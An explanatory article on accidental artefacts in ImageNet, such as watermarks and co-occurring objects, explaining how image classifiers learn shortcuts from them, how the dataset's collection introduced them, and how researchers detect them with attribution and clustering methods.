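# Dataset artefacts in ImageNet and the shortcuts models learn from them

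## What is a dataset artefact, and when does a model's use of it become a shortcut?

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and compare object-recognition models. A dataset artefact is an accidental feature of the images that goes along with a label because of how people made, gathered or processed them, not because of what the label means. Examples include a seller's watermark on product photographs and a grey border around many pictures of one kind of object. A model can learn to use the watermark as evidence for the label. It then gives right answers for a poor reason, and may give wrong ones when the watermark appears on images of other things.

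### ImageNet and the models trained on it

The full ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and by August 2014 it held about 14.2 million images in 21,841 categories. Most research uses a smaller selection that the organisers of a yearly competition fixed in 2012. "ImageNet" here means that selection, also known as ILSVRC2012 or ImageNet-1k. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a set of 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 training images, 732 to 1,300 per class. Researchers can check a model on a further 50,000 validation images, 50 per class, that were not used in training. The organisers scored competition entries on another 100,000 test images, whose labels they did not release. The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and each has one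 label.

In supervised training, a model takes in the pixels of an image and outputs 1,000 scores, called logits, one for each class. The probability of class c is exp(z_c) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j, where z stands for a logit. The loss for one image is −log p, where p is the probability of the labelled class, and training changes the model's weights in small steps only to lower the loss. The label "goldfish" comes with no definition of a goldfish, and the standard procedure doesn't use the object's outline. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the labelled object in an average class fills only 35.8% of the picture. The model can also learn to use any regularity in the remaining pixels that lowers the loss.

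A network trained in this way is useful beyond its 1,000 classes. Engineers often remove the last layer, which computes the logits, and keep the rest as a pretrained encoder, which turns any image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. A new task, such as telling healthy leaves from diseased ones, may then need only a small classifier on top of those features. If that classifier is linear and the encoder stays frozen, it is called a linear probe. Because of this reuse, an oddity in ImageNet can matter to people who don't use its classes.

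### From artefact to shortcut

Researchers who study explanations of model decisions call a model's right answer a Clever Hans effect when it depends on an artefact. The name comes from a horse that drew crowds in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small involuntary movements of the questioner, whose tension rose as the taps approached the right number and eased when they reached it. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not.

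Shortcut is the more general term. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use it for a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Their example is a small three-layer network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers controlled for position. At least three rules would have worked equally well on the training pictures: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or go by position. The result also depended partly on the type of network, since a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have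 learned this shortcut.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as a correlation in the data between the label and a feature that is not relevant to the task. It becomes a shortcut only once a model bases its decisions on it. The survey also sorts spurious correlations by origin. Some come from the world, since waterbirds appear on water more often than landbirds do. Others come from sampling, as when a photographer's signature appears on the waterbird pictures in a collection and on none of the landbird pictures. Watermarks and borders in ImageNet are of the sampling kind. When an object often appears beside the labelled one, the correlation comes partly from the world and partly from photographers' habits.

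### Present, detectable, used, harmful

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, found a Chinese watermark on a group of ImageNet pictures of cartons. We would need further evidence to show that models recognise cartons by the watermark, and separate evidence to show that they get cartons wrong.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| The artefact is present | A count shows the mark on a larger share of one class than of the others |
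| The model can detect it | A linear classifier on the model's features separates marked images from unmarked ones |
| The model uses it | Adding or removing the mark changes the logits or the prediction |
| The use causes errors | The model fails on images that lack the mark, or on images of other classes that carry it |

A network can detect an artefact without using it, because its inner layers can hold information that its final scores hardly depend on. To find such information, Anders and colleagues use a concept activation vector, here called a concept direction. They take two sets of images, one with a property and one without it, and train a linear classifier to separate the network's representations of the two sets at a given layer. The classifier's weights form a direction in feature space that represents the property. The existence of this direction shows that the information is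 available at that layer. A separate test of whether the network uses the information is to move an image's representation along the direction and check whether the prediction changes.

The same researchers also ran an experiment in which every training set contained an artefact, but only some of the networks seemed to rely on it. They made ten versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In each version they gave about 20% of the images of one digit a distinctive colour and left all the other images white. They trained one network on each version and then tested it on validation images that all had the colour. For the versions with coloured zeros, threes, sixes, sevens and nines, accuracy fell below 30%, and the networks tended to classify any coloured digit as the one that had been coloured in training. The networks for twos and fours seemed to have learned little or no association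 between the colour and the class, although the colour was about as common in their training data as in the other versions.

Accuracy was 98 to 99% on clean images and fell in all ten cases, even for the network trained with coloured twos, whose wrong answers did not cluster on that class. A fall in accuracy after someone inserts a mark is therefore weak evidence that the model connects the mark with a particular label, because the mark may simply have made the image unfamiliar. The pattern of wrong answers is better evidence of such a connection.

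Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) show in *Localized Shortcut Removal* how relying on an artefact can cause errors. They overlaid a logo or a text watermark that gave away the class on greyscale images from two similar-looking ImageNet classes, goose and pelican. A network trained without either mark reached 78.9% accuracy on clean images. On the same images, networks trained with the logo reached 51.9%, and those trained with the watermark reached 52.4%. Guessing between two equally common classes would score 50%, so the networks trained with marks had learned almost nothing about the birds. This is more extreme than the usual case in ImageNet, where an artefact tends to appear in only some of a class's images and the model still has to tell the rest apart by what they show.

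### What a mark is worth as evidence

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a learning procedure would pick up a mark that most pictures of a class do not even have. Suppose that 1,000 classes are equally common, and that a certain watermark appears on 10% of the pictures of buckets and on 0.02% of the pictures in every other class. Before anyone looks at a picture, the probability that its label is "bucket" is 0.1%. Bayes' rule gives the probability once the watermark is in view:

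P(bucket | mark) = (0.001 × 0.10) / (0.001 × 0.10 + 0.999 × 0.0002) ≈ 0.33

The mark alone, without a visible bucket, raises the probability from 0.1% to about 33%. Counting pictures gives the same answer. With 1,300 training images in each class, 130 bucket pictures carry the mark, and so do about 260 pictures across the other 999 classes, so a third of all marked pictures show buckets. The absence of the mark lowers the probability only slightly, from 0.1% to 0.09%.

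The mark is 500 times as frequent among buckets as in any other class, so it multiplies the odds of "bucket" against any single rival by 500. This is equivalent to adding the natural logarithm of 500, about 6.2, to the bucket logit. Suppose the object in a marked picture, judged by its appearance alone, has odds of 20 to 1 of being a barrel rather than a bucket, and that within each class the mark is equally likely whatever the object looks like. The combined odds are then 500 to 20, or 25 to 1, in favour of "bucket".

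This conclusion is correct for pictures from the same source. Among marked pictures that look like this one, buckets outnumber barrels 25 to 1, so a model that ignored the watermark would be less accurate. But if the frequencies later change so that 10% of the pictures in every class have the watermark, it no longer helps to identify the class, and a model that still adds 6.2 to the bucket score will label many marked barrels as buckets.

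This is hard to detect with an ordinary benchmark. Validation and test images often contain the same spurious correlations as the training images, so accuracy stays high during model selection and evaluation (Delzer and Bender, 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*). In the invented example, marked pictures are also rare. A validation set of 50,000 pictures with the same proportions would contain 5 marked buckets and about 10 marked pictures of other things. If a model got all 10 of those wrong because of the watermark, its overall accuracy would fall by 0.02 of a percentage point.

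A real network can give a mark less weight than Bayes' rule would, as the MNIST networks for twos and fours did, but it can also give it more. Delzer and Bender describe a simplicity bias, a tendency of deep networks to prefer features that are easy to fit when several features predict the label, and they list watermarks and colour casts among the easy ones. According to the Darmstadt survey, models also tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious one. A watermark that looks the same in every picture is much less noisy than the shape of a bucket.

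### How a mark tilts a decision boundary

Bayes' rule explains why the mark is useful, but not why a model should change at all if it already classifies every training picture correctly. Anders and colleagues explain this with logistic regression, the simplest classifier related to neural networks. It computes a weighted sum of the inputs, s = w₁x + w₂y + b, and turns the sum into a probability. The line where s = 0 is the decision boundary between the two classes.

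In their example, classes A and B differ along the vertical axis y, which stands for the object itself. A model trained on clean data learns a horizontal boundary midway between the two groups. The researchers then add an artefact to some members of class A, which shifts those points to the right along x, and retrain the model. The old boundary still separates the classes perfectly, but the model learns a rotated boundary that also classifies every training point correctly.

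The boundary rotates because the loss is never exactly zero, even for a correctly classified point, and keeps shrinking as the point gets further from the boundary. When w₁ is zero, all the marked points of class A push it in the same direction, because a small weight on x moves them further onto the correct side. Class B has no marked points to push it back. Training also penalises large weights, but the penalty grows with the square of the weight, so its slope is zero at w₁ = 0 and it cannot keep w₁ there.

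For illustration, let w₁ = −1, w₂ = 3 and b = 0, with a positive score meaning B. An unmarked B at x = 0, y = 1 scores 3, and an unmarked A at x = 0, y = −1 scores −3. A marked A at x = 4, y = −1 scores −7, which is correct by a wide margin. A marked B, which never appeared in training, lies at x = 4, y = 1 and scores −4 + 3 = −1, so the model classifies it as an A. Researchers create this combination in an artefact insertion test, in which they add a mark to clean test images of other classes and measure how the predictions change. The final layer of a deep network is also linear, so the same reasoning applies, although the directions of the mark and the object will rarely be as close to perpendicular as they are in the drawing.

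### Label errors, adversarial examples and backdoors

Artefacts are different from label errors, which are wrong labels on pictures. An image can contain an artefact and still be labelled correctly, as the watermarked carton is, so a dataset with perfect labels could be full of artefacts. Russakovsky and colleagues found 5 label errors when they checked 1,500 images from their own test set, but that result is not evidence about artefacts.

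Adversarial examples are images that someone has altered, often invisibly, to make a model fail. Anders and colleagues distinguish them from artefacts because an attacker computes the change for one image and it has no effect on others. This is a little too strong, since the Darmstadt survey mentions universal perturbations, which are single patterns that an attacker can add to any image. The two are also related, since Geirhos and colleagues see adversarial examples as partly a consequence of shortcut learning, on the view that the tiny changes alter patterns that really do predict the label in the training data.

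Backdoors are the closest parallel to shortcuts learned from dataset artefacts. An attacker adds a trigger, such as a small coloured patch, to some training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained model behaves normally on images without the trigger, but when the trigger is present it predicts the attacker's class whatever the image shows. In the survey's terms, this is a spurious correlation induced on purpose.

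The difference in strength comes from what else is in the picture. A watermarked picture of a carton still shows a carton, so the model has good evidence for the label apart from the watermark. In a picture of a ship that an attacker has relabelled "airplane", only the trigger supports the label. During training, each image pushes up the logit of its labelled class with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that class. If the carton itself brings p to 0.98, the push is only 0.02, and little of that goes to the watermark. If the ship's shape leaves p for "airplane" at 0.01, the push is 0.99, and unless the network memorises individual pictures, it can reduce the push only by giving the trigger enough weight to override everything else. This assumes the network has already learned what the objects look like. Early in training it has not, so a mark that is easy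 to learn can gain weight before the object does.

An artefact of this kind is also harder to notice, because the affected pictures look like ordinary members of their class and have the right label, and the model classifies most of them correctly with or without the mark. Anders and colleagues planted the same small patch in CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny images, once as a backdoor and once as an artefact. A standard search for outliers picked out the backdoor images perfectly but did hardly better than chance on the artefact.

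A detection program cannot determine intent from pixels. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, show that without assumptions about the structure of the training data, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur in it naturally. Their detection method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. This is reasonable for a trigger that has to override the object, but much less so for a watermark on a tenth of the images in one class.

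### Who decides what counts as an artefact

Statistics can show that a feature goes along with a label, but not that a model should ignore it. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", although people often agree about it. Which features are relevant depends on the task. In the Darmstadt survey's waterbird example, the water in the background is spurious if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but relevant if the task is to classify them by habitat, in which case the shape of the bird is the distraction.

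ImageNet's organisers showed annotators a definition of each category and asked whether each picture contained an object of that kind. That question is the best guide to what a label should cover. On that reading, a label means that a certain object is present, and a watermark, a border or a neighbouring object is not part of its meaning. The organisers knew that models might rely on something else, so in 2011 they added a second task that required models to draw a box around the object as well as name it. This was meant to test whether models had learned the appearance of the object rather than its surroundings.

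But Russakovsky and colleagues also say that the competition's purpose is to estimate the content of photographs for retrieval and automatic annotation. Someone who wants to sort holiday pictures from the same websites may be content with a model that uses the beach to recognise swimming trunks. Hardly anyone would defend a model's use of the watermark to recognise cartons, but its use of bare chests to recognise swimming trunks, which Anders and colleagues class as a Clever Hans feature, is more debatable. Anders and colleagues based their reference list of ImageNet classes with artefacts on the class descriptions and what they call their own subjective understanding of the pictures. Another team with another purpose could draw up a somewhat different list from the same images.

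## How did artefacts get into ImageNet?

The researchers who built ImageNet collected its photographs by searching the web for each category. They paid people to pick out the results that showed the right kind of object, then labelled those pictures with the category they had searched for. The search results could contain artefacts, and this check was not designed to catch them.

### Collecting candidate images

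Each WordNet entry lists the synonyms for one concept and gives a short definition. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) explain in *ImageNet* that they used the synonyms as search queries, and added the word for a parent category if it also appeared in the definition. WordNet defines a whippet as a small dog of greyhound type, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". To find more pictures and more variety, they translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using WordNets in those languages. A poster from ImageNet (2009) lists the search engines as Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr.

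A search engine typically returned between a few hundred and a thousand images per query, and only about 10% of web image results were accurate. The team therefore gathered an average of more than 10,000 candidates per category. At that rate, 10,000 candidates would include about 1,000 usable pictures, roughly the number of training images per class in the 2012 competition. Based on these rough averages, the team probably had few good pictures to spare and could not easily have discarded those with watermarks.

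Sellers' photographs probably came in at this stage. According to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), each image's first label was assigned automatically from information at its source, such as a description or a category. A shop that sells cartons writes "carton" next to its pictures, so a search for cartons finds them, along with anything the shop has printed over them. Each query belonged to one category, so a batch of pictures from one website would tend to end up in one class, and the shop's watermark would become associated with that label. The Chinese watermark on ImageNet's carton images may have come in through the Chinese-language queries.

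The order of search results can add another bias. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) collected a new test set from Flickr and sorted the search results by upload date, because other orderings might favour images that existing ImageNet models could recognise. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) avoided Google because its image search already relied on models trained with human labels. Search engines in 2009 were not trained on ImageNet, but any ranking that favours certain websites or a certain style of picture affects what a class looks like.

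Deng and colleagues checked that their pictures were varied by averaging the images in a category, shrinking the average to 32 by 32 pixels and measuring the size of the compressed file. Varied pictures average out to a grey blur, which compresses to a small file. By this test, ImageNet was more varied than Caltech101, an older collection, in four categories of mammals. But the test would barely detect a watermark. If a tenth of the pictures have a watermark in the same place, it appears in the average at a tenth of its contrast, and it is even fainter if its position varies.

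### What the workers checked

The team then hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw the category's definition, with a link to Wikipedia, and selected the candidate images that contained an object in that category. The team wanted variety, so it encouraged them to accept images regardless of occlusion, clutter or the number of objects. Workers were right to accept a watermarked picture of a carton because it contained a carton.

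Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues later rebuilt this task for *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020). They also told workers to ignore text in the scene and to reject drawings and paintings. They adapted their interface from an earlier replication, so the original wording may have been different, but these instructions fit a task in which only the object matters.

Several workers voted on whether each image belonged in its category. To decide how many votes were enough, Deng and colleagues had at least ten people judge each image in a first sample from every category, then calculated how likely an image was to belong, given its votes. After two votes in favour and none against, the probability was 0.97 for "cat" but only 0.83 for "Burmese cat". Workers then voted on each remaining image until the probability reached a fixed threshold, so difficult categories needed more votes.

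This procedure protects against careless or confused workers, but not against watermarks. The vote may even have favoured some artefacts, because workers are likely to agree sooner on a catalogue photograph, which shows one object clearly against a plain background, than on a cluttered snapshot. Comparing how often the two kinds of picture passed would test this.

### How the search query became the label

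The workers judged one proposed label at a time and did not know what the other 999 classes were. Tsipras and colleagues tested how much this mattered, using 10,000 validation images, ten from each class. For each image, they combined the ImageNet label with the top five predictions of ten models, which gave about 14 possible labels. They then asked new workers the original yes-or-no question about each label separately. The images were shown in grids of 48, and nine workers saw each grid.

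For nearly 40% of the images, workers chose another label at least as often as the ImageNet label. For more than 70%, they chose another label at least half as often as the ImageNet label. Even when an image seemed to show a single object, they sometimes accepted as many as ten labels.

This result shows that workers would often have accepted a different label just as readily, so in those cases the search query decided the label. If the search engine returned the wrong kind of terrier, the workers were unlikely to notice. The result does not mean that 40% of the labels are wrong, because the alternatives were labels that a model had rated as plausible, and few people can tell apart the 24 terrier breeds in ImageNet.

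A second experiment covered the 6,761 images for which the first had left more than one plausible label. Workers saw several candidate labels side by side, chose one for each object, and said which object was the main one. They selected far fewer labels per object than in the first experiment, which suggests that the yes-or-no question had caused part of the confusion.

Tsipras and colleagues found objects from at least two ImageNet classes in 2,156 of their 10,000 images. In 650 of these, most workers named something other than the labelled object as the main one. The label "pickelhaube", for example, refers to a spiked helmet, but the wearer is often also in military uniform, which is a separate class and takes up more of the picture.

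Because each image has only one label, such neighbours can become artefacts. Training raises the logit of the labelled class and lowers every other logit with a strength equal to the probability the model gives that class. Suppose an image labelled "pickelhaube" shows a soldier in a spiked helmet and uniform, and the model gives "military uniform" a probability of 0.4. Training then lowers the "military uniform" logit with a strength of 0.4, even though the uniform is there. If this happens often, the model can learn to treat a uniform as evidence for "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suspect that something like this happened, because models still predicted the ImageNet label far more often than chance when people considered another object more important.

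### New labels for the validation set

In *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues replaced the validation labels for three reasons. Many pictures show several equally prominent objects. Workers who see only one proposed label accept answers they would reject if they knew the alternatives, so a feather boa was labelled "quill" and a school bus "passenger car". Finally, some pairs of classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", cover the same objects.

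"Are we done with ImageNet?" collected new labels by having people judge labels proposed by models. The researchers started with 19 models and looked for a small group that together would still propose nearly every correct label, using 256 images labelled by five computer-vision experts as the test. Six models covered 97.1% of the correct labels, with an average of 7.4 proposals per image. If all the models agreed with the original label, the researchers kept it without human review. Five workers examined each of the other 24,889 images and saw up to eight labels at once.

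The researchers combined the answers with a statistical method that estimates how often each worker makes mistakes. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth vote because that label indirectly drew on expert websites. They got 57,553 labels for 46,837 images and dropped the 3,163 images that received no label. Under their new measure, ReaL accuracy, a prediction is correct if it matches any of an image's labels.

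Beyer and colleagues also used the new labels to test whether models had learned biases in the original labelling. If a picture shows a computer, a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, and the original label is an arbitrary choice among them, a model cannot do better than pick one at random. For pictures labelled "desktop computer", random picking would match the original label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best models in 2020, matched it 71.1% of the time, and the older VGG16 matched it 60.0% of the time. They concluded that models had gained accuracy by exploiting these biases.

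Some of that bias may be harmless. A search for "desktop computer" probably finds pictures of the whole machine, while a search for "monitor" finds more close-ups of screens, so a model could guess the label from the most prominent object. This cannot fully explain the models' accuracy, because they also did well on pictures in which people considered an object other than the labelled one more prominent.

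Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the entire validation set again in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. EVA-02, a model with supervised ImageNet training, scored 91.33% on the old labels and 91.38% on the new ones. GPT-5.4, a general model that handles text and images, rose from 72.54% to 77.64%. On the 2,763 images that show a single ImageNet class other than the labelled one, GPT-5.4 was right 46.1% of the time and EVA-02 only 35.6%, even though EVA-02 scored much higher overall. This pattern would be expected if EVA-02 had learned the old labelling habits. However, the annotators saw suggestions from language models during a later round of checks, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that model predictions may have influenced the annotators' choices.

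### Which faults produce artefacts

These audits examined labels and objects, not watermarks or borders. Volkov and colleagues did mark images in which a person has to read visible text to identify the object, but that is different from recording whether a seller's name is printed across the picture. The audits' counts therefore show how often the collection procedure went wrong in ways that could create artefacts, but not how many ImageNet pictures contain them.

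| Fault | Extent | Counted by | Does it create an artefact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | About 12% of validation images | Volkov and colleagues | Only if the mislabelled pictures have something else in common |
| Objects from several classes under one label | 33.3% of validation images | Volkov and colleagues | Yes, if the same classes keep appearing together |
| Identical picture under different labels | 797 validation images have a copy in the training set | Kisel and colleagues | No, because the labels contradict each other |
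| Nearly identical pictures, mostly with the same label | 269 validation images match 400 training images | Kisel and colleagues | Yes, if a scene or template recurs in one class |

**Wrong labels.** The 12% includes 1,387 images that show several ImageNet classes but not the labelled one, and 1,886 that show none of the 1,000 classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark built from images in the second group, starts from 2,597 rather than 1,886, perhaps because Volkov and colleagues were still verifying their annotations. Either way, the error rate is far above the 0.3% that Russakovsky and colleagues found in the competition's test set, although the organisers had randomly divided one pool of images between the test and validation sets. The most likely reason for the gap is that someone who checks only whether a proposed label looks right will miss errors that become obvious next to the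 correct label.

Many of these errors are systematic. WordNet defines a "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but a search for those words also finds tigers. OpenCLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, classified 23.8% of the training images in that class as tigers, and Kisel and colleagues use this figure as an estimate of the true share. *Visual Ground Truth Construction as Faceted Classification* (Giunchiglia, Bagchi and Diao, 2022) argues that ImageNet's labelling mistakes happen partly because the same picture can fit several descriptions, not only because of carelessness.

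Systematic labelling errors can create an artefact if the mislabelled images share a setting. Kisel and colleagues had an expert relabel the 50 validation images of "black-footed ferret", a wild species. Only one was labelled correctly, and 80% showed domestic ferrets. People often photograph pet ferrets indoors or with their owners, so a model could learn to associate hands or carpets with the wild species.

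Estimates of the share of images that show more than one class range from about 15%, using the labels of Beyer and colleagues, to 33.3% in the latest audit. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports roughly 40% for a selection of 625 classes. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) suggests that such estimates may differ because of sampling and annotation rules. Beyer and colleagues did not have people check images on which the models agreed, so they could have missed additional objects there. Volkov and colleagues first labelled every visible object, however small, but later labelled only what a person notices at first glance.

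In 15,279 of the 16,666 multi-class images in the latest audit, the original label is correct but incomplete. Correcting wrong labels would not change these images, but a model can learn from them to confuse an object with another that usually appears beside it.

Deng and colleagues removed duplicates within each category but not across categories, so a photograph found in searches for two categories could end up in both. Kisel and colleagues compared pixels and found 5,836 training images with at least one exact copy elsewhere in the training set. They report that 5,724 groups of copies span different classes, but 5,836 images cannot form that many groups, so 5,724 is probably the number of images. The validation set contains another 29 pairs of copies with conflicting labels.

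A model that has memorised a training picture will repeat the training label for a copy in the benchmark, which counts as an error if the copy is labelled differently. Removing exact duplicates raised the accuracy of the ImageNet-trained model EfficientNetV2 from 85.56% to 86.57%. The duplicates distort the score, but they do not cause the model to associate a particular mark with one class.

Kisel and colleagues count as near-duplicates cropped, mirrored or recoloured versions of a photograph, versions with added text, and pictures of the same thing from slightly different angles. Removing exact copies leaves behind images made from a product template that sellers reuse with small changes, like one that recurs among ImageNet's laptops. The problem is hard to detect from overall accuracy, which changed by less than 0.1 percentage points when the researchers removed near-duplicates from the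 validation set.

**Resizing** can also introduce artefacts. ImageNet pictures vary in size, averaging about 400 by 350 pixels, and users typically scale them to 256 by 256. Small print may become unreadable, but a model can still use its position and texture. If many pictures in a class came from a website with small thumbnails, enlarging them would make that class look slightly blurred.

### Differences between the training and validation sets

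The training images come from the existing ImageNet. The organisers collected the validation and test images separately, up to three years later, by a procedure intended to be the same. Tsipras and colleagues assumed that the validation set would show the same systematic problems as the training set. This is reasonable for problems caused by the question the workers were asked, but Kisel and colleagues found classes in which the training and validation images differ.

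The "canoe" class in the training set consists mainly of canoes, with many kayaks and other boats mixed in, but all 50 validation pictures show kayaks. OpenCLIP recognised 48% of them when researchers gave it the class name "canoe", and all of them when they changed the name to "kayak". This is a mismatch in what the label covers, and does not in itself create an artefact. In the "planetarium" class, 34 of the 50 validation pictures show the same building in Buenos Aires, which also appears many times in the training set among a wider range of planetariums. A model can get 68% of this class right by recognising that one building, so the way people gathered the pictures has produced an artefact that can raise a model's score.

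It is also unclear whether the training and validation images came from the same websites. Russakovsky and colleagues describe collecting all the images with the same strategy, using several search engines. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* describes its own collection of images from Flickr as similar to how the original validation set was collected. If the validation images came mostly from Flickr, where people share their own photographs, shop watermarks would be rarer in them than in the training set. A model could then have learned to rely on a watermark that appears in hundreds of training images but in only a few of the validation images used as the standard test.

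## How are artefacts found among more than a million images?

Looking at every ImageNet training image for ten seconds would take one person about 3,560 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. That person would also have to notice that a mark recurs in one class, and still would not know whether a model uses it. Researchers therefore use a trained model to narrow the search to a few suspicious features or groups of images, which people then usually have to judge.

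### What an attribution map can show

An attribution map is a heat map of how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction. Anders and colleagues compute theirs with layer-wise relevance propagation, a procedure that takes the score of one class and shares it out backwards through the network. In its simplest form, a neuron with relevance R passes this amount to input neuron i:

R × aᵢwᵢ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ

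Here a is the activity of an input neuron and w is the weight of its connection. The amounts add up to R, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. The pixels with the highest values are the ones that did most to raise the score.

A map like this can show that a prediction of "garbage truck" relied on a line of text in one corner, but not whether the same text appears in other pictures of garbage trucks. To find out, someone would have to compare up to 1,300 maps for this class alone, and they might not notice the pattern. A test with a concept direction avoids reading maps, but it needs examples of the artefact, and someone has to suspect the artefact before they can collect them.

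### Why a search for unusual images fails

A less demanding approach looks for images that a network represents differently from the rest of their class. Tran and colleagues developed one such method, spectral signatures, to defend against backdoors. For each image with a given label, it takes the network's feature vector a and subtracts the label's average vector ā. It then finds the direction v in which these differences vary most and gives each image the outlier score ((a − ā) · v)².

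Anders and colleagues tried this on two altered copies of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. In one copy they put a grey patch of 3 by 3 pixels on 25% of the aeroplanes and kept the labels unchanged. In the other they put the patch on 10% of all the images and relabelled those images as "airplane". They trained a simple convolutional network on each copy and ranked the images by outlier score.

A ROC curve was used to measure how well the ranking picked out the patched images. It plots the share of patched images found against the share of unpatched images wrongly flagged, at every cut-off. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patched image ranks above a randomly chosen unpatched one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1.0 and a random one has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 1.0 for the backdoor patch and only marginally above 0.5 for the artefact patch.

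Nearly all the backdoor images show other things, such as ships or dogs, but are labelled "airplane". The search finds these misplaced objects regardless of what the patch looks like. In the other copy, every patched image shows an aeroplane, so the direction of greatest variation probably reflects ordinary differences between aeroplane pictures.

The backdoor patch was on four times as many images as the artefact patch, since a quarter of one class in ten is 2.5% of the training set. This may explain part of the gap. Both networks were also weak, with 49.1% accuracy on clean images for the artefact copy and 46.6% for the backdoor copy.

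### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, groups the attribution maps of a class instead of its images. Pictures of two different trucks can therefore fall in the same group because the model relied on the same corner of each picture. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced the method and worked out the groups largely by hand, class by class. Anders and colleagues automated enough of the work to rank all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

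1. **Attribution maps.** They compute a map for every image of a class, always for the score of that class.
2. **Similarity graph.** They link each map to the maps most similar to it.
3. **Spectral embedding.** They turn the graph into a matrix called a graph Laplacian and calculate its leading eigenvectors, which take similar values for maps with strong links. Each image then has a short row of numbers, one from each eigenvector, and images with similar maps have similar rows.
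4. **Clusters.** They divide the rows into clusters with standard algorithms and repeat this for different numbers of clusters.
5. **Separability score.** They measure how clearly the clusters separate and average the result over all the clusterings.
6. **Human inspection.** They plot the images of high-scoring classes in two dimensions, look for isolated clusters, and examine the pictures and maps in them.

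The separability score uses Fisher discriminant analysis, which compares the distance between clusters with the spread inside them. If x is an image's row, μₖ the mean of cluster k and μ the overall mean, the two quantities are:

S_within = Σₖ Σ_{x in k} (x − μₖ)(x − μₖ)ᵀ

S_between = Σₖ (μₖ − μ)(μₖ − μ)ᵀ

The analysis looks for the directions in which S_between is largest relative to S_within, and the normalised result is the separability R of that clustering. The score of the class is the average over all m clusterings:

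τ = (1/m) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ)

Suppose, in one dimension, that one cluster has members at −1 and 1 and another at 9 and 11. The spread within the clusters is 4 and the spread between them is 50, so the ratio is 12.5 before normalisation. If the members are instead at −4 and 4 and at 6 and 14, the centres are the same but the ratio falls to about 0.8. A high τ therefore means that the pictures of a class fall into distinct groups according to where the model's evidence lies.

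### How well the score points to artefacts

Anders and colleagues ranked the ImageNet classes by τ for VGG16, a convolutional network from 2014. "Laptop" stood out because of a large cluster of almost identical images. To check the ranking, they examined the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random, judged which contained an artefact, and drew a ROC curve for each group. The AUC was high for the top 20 and essentially at chance level for the other two groups, where they found artefacts only sporadically.

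Each ROC curve compares classes within one group. In the top 20, classes with artefacts tended to score higher than classes without them. The curve does not measure how much more common artefacts are in the top 20 than elsewhere, which would require a count in each group. With only 20 classes, changing a few judgements about which ones have artefacts could move the curve noticeably. A low score does not rule out artefacts, because the bottom group must have included at least one class with an artefact for its ROC curve to be drawn.

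The coloured digits give a stricter test because the researchers knew where they had put the artefact. They divided the maps for each altered digit into two clusters, the correct number, and kept the maps' colour channels separate. Adding the channels together, as people often do for display, would have hidden the colour. The score was high for zeros, ones, threes, sixes, sevens and nines. This fits the earlier accuracy results for all but the ones, where the network confused comparatively few coloured digits. The score for eights was close to zero, although that network often mistook other coloured digits for eights. SpRAy thus missed an artefact that the network had learned, in conditions more favourable than any in ImageNet.

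A high τ score can also come from something harmless. Anders and colleagues repeated the analysis with attributions from deeper layers of VGG16 and left out one cluster at a time to see which contributed most to the score. For "laptop", the score was highest at the pixel level, and the main cluster showed the same digitally rendered lid with different patterns. For "swimming trunks", it was highest at an intermediate layer, where the two most distinct clusters contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The male upper bodies that the researchers count as an artefact first appeared in the third most distinct of the 32 clusters.

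Maps of pixels look alike when the important region is in the same place, as it is for a template or a border. A bare chest can appear anywhere in the picture, so it is easier to find in deeper layers, which depend less on exact position. Someone who ran the analysis only on pixels, or looked only at the most distinct cluster, could easily miss the bare chest.

### Asking people to name the features

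In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) start from individual neurons. They use a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, because single neurons in such networks often respond to things people can recognise. The layer before the logits has 2,048 neurons. For each class, they multiply each neuron's average activity on images the network assigns to that class by the neuron's weight for the class. This gives the neuron's average contribution to the class's logit, and they keep the five neurons with the highest values.

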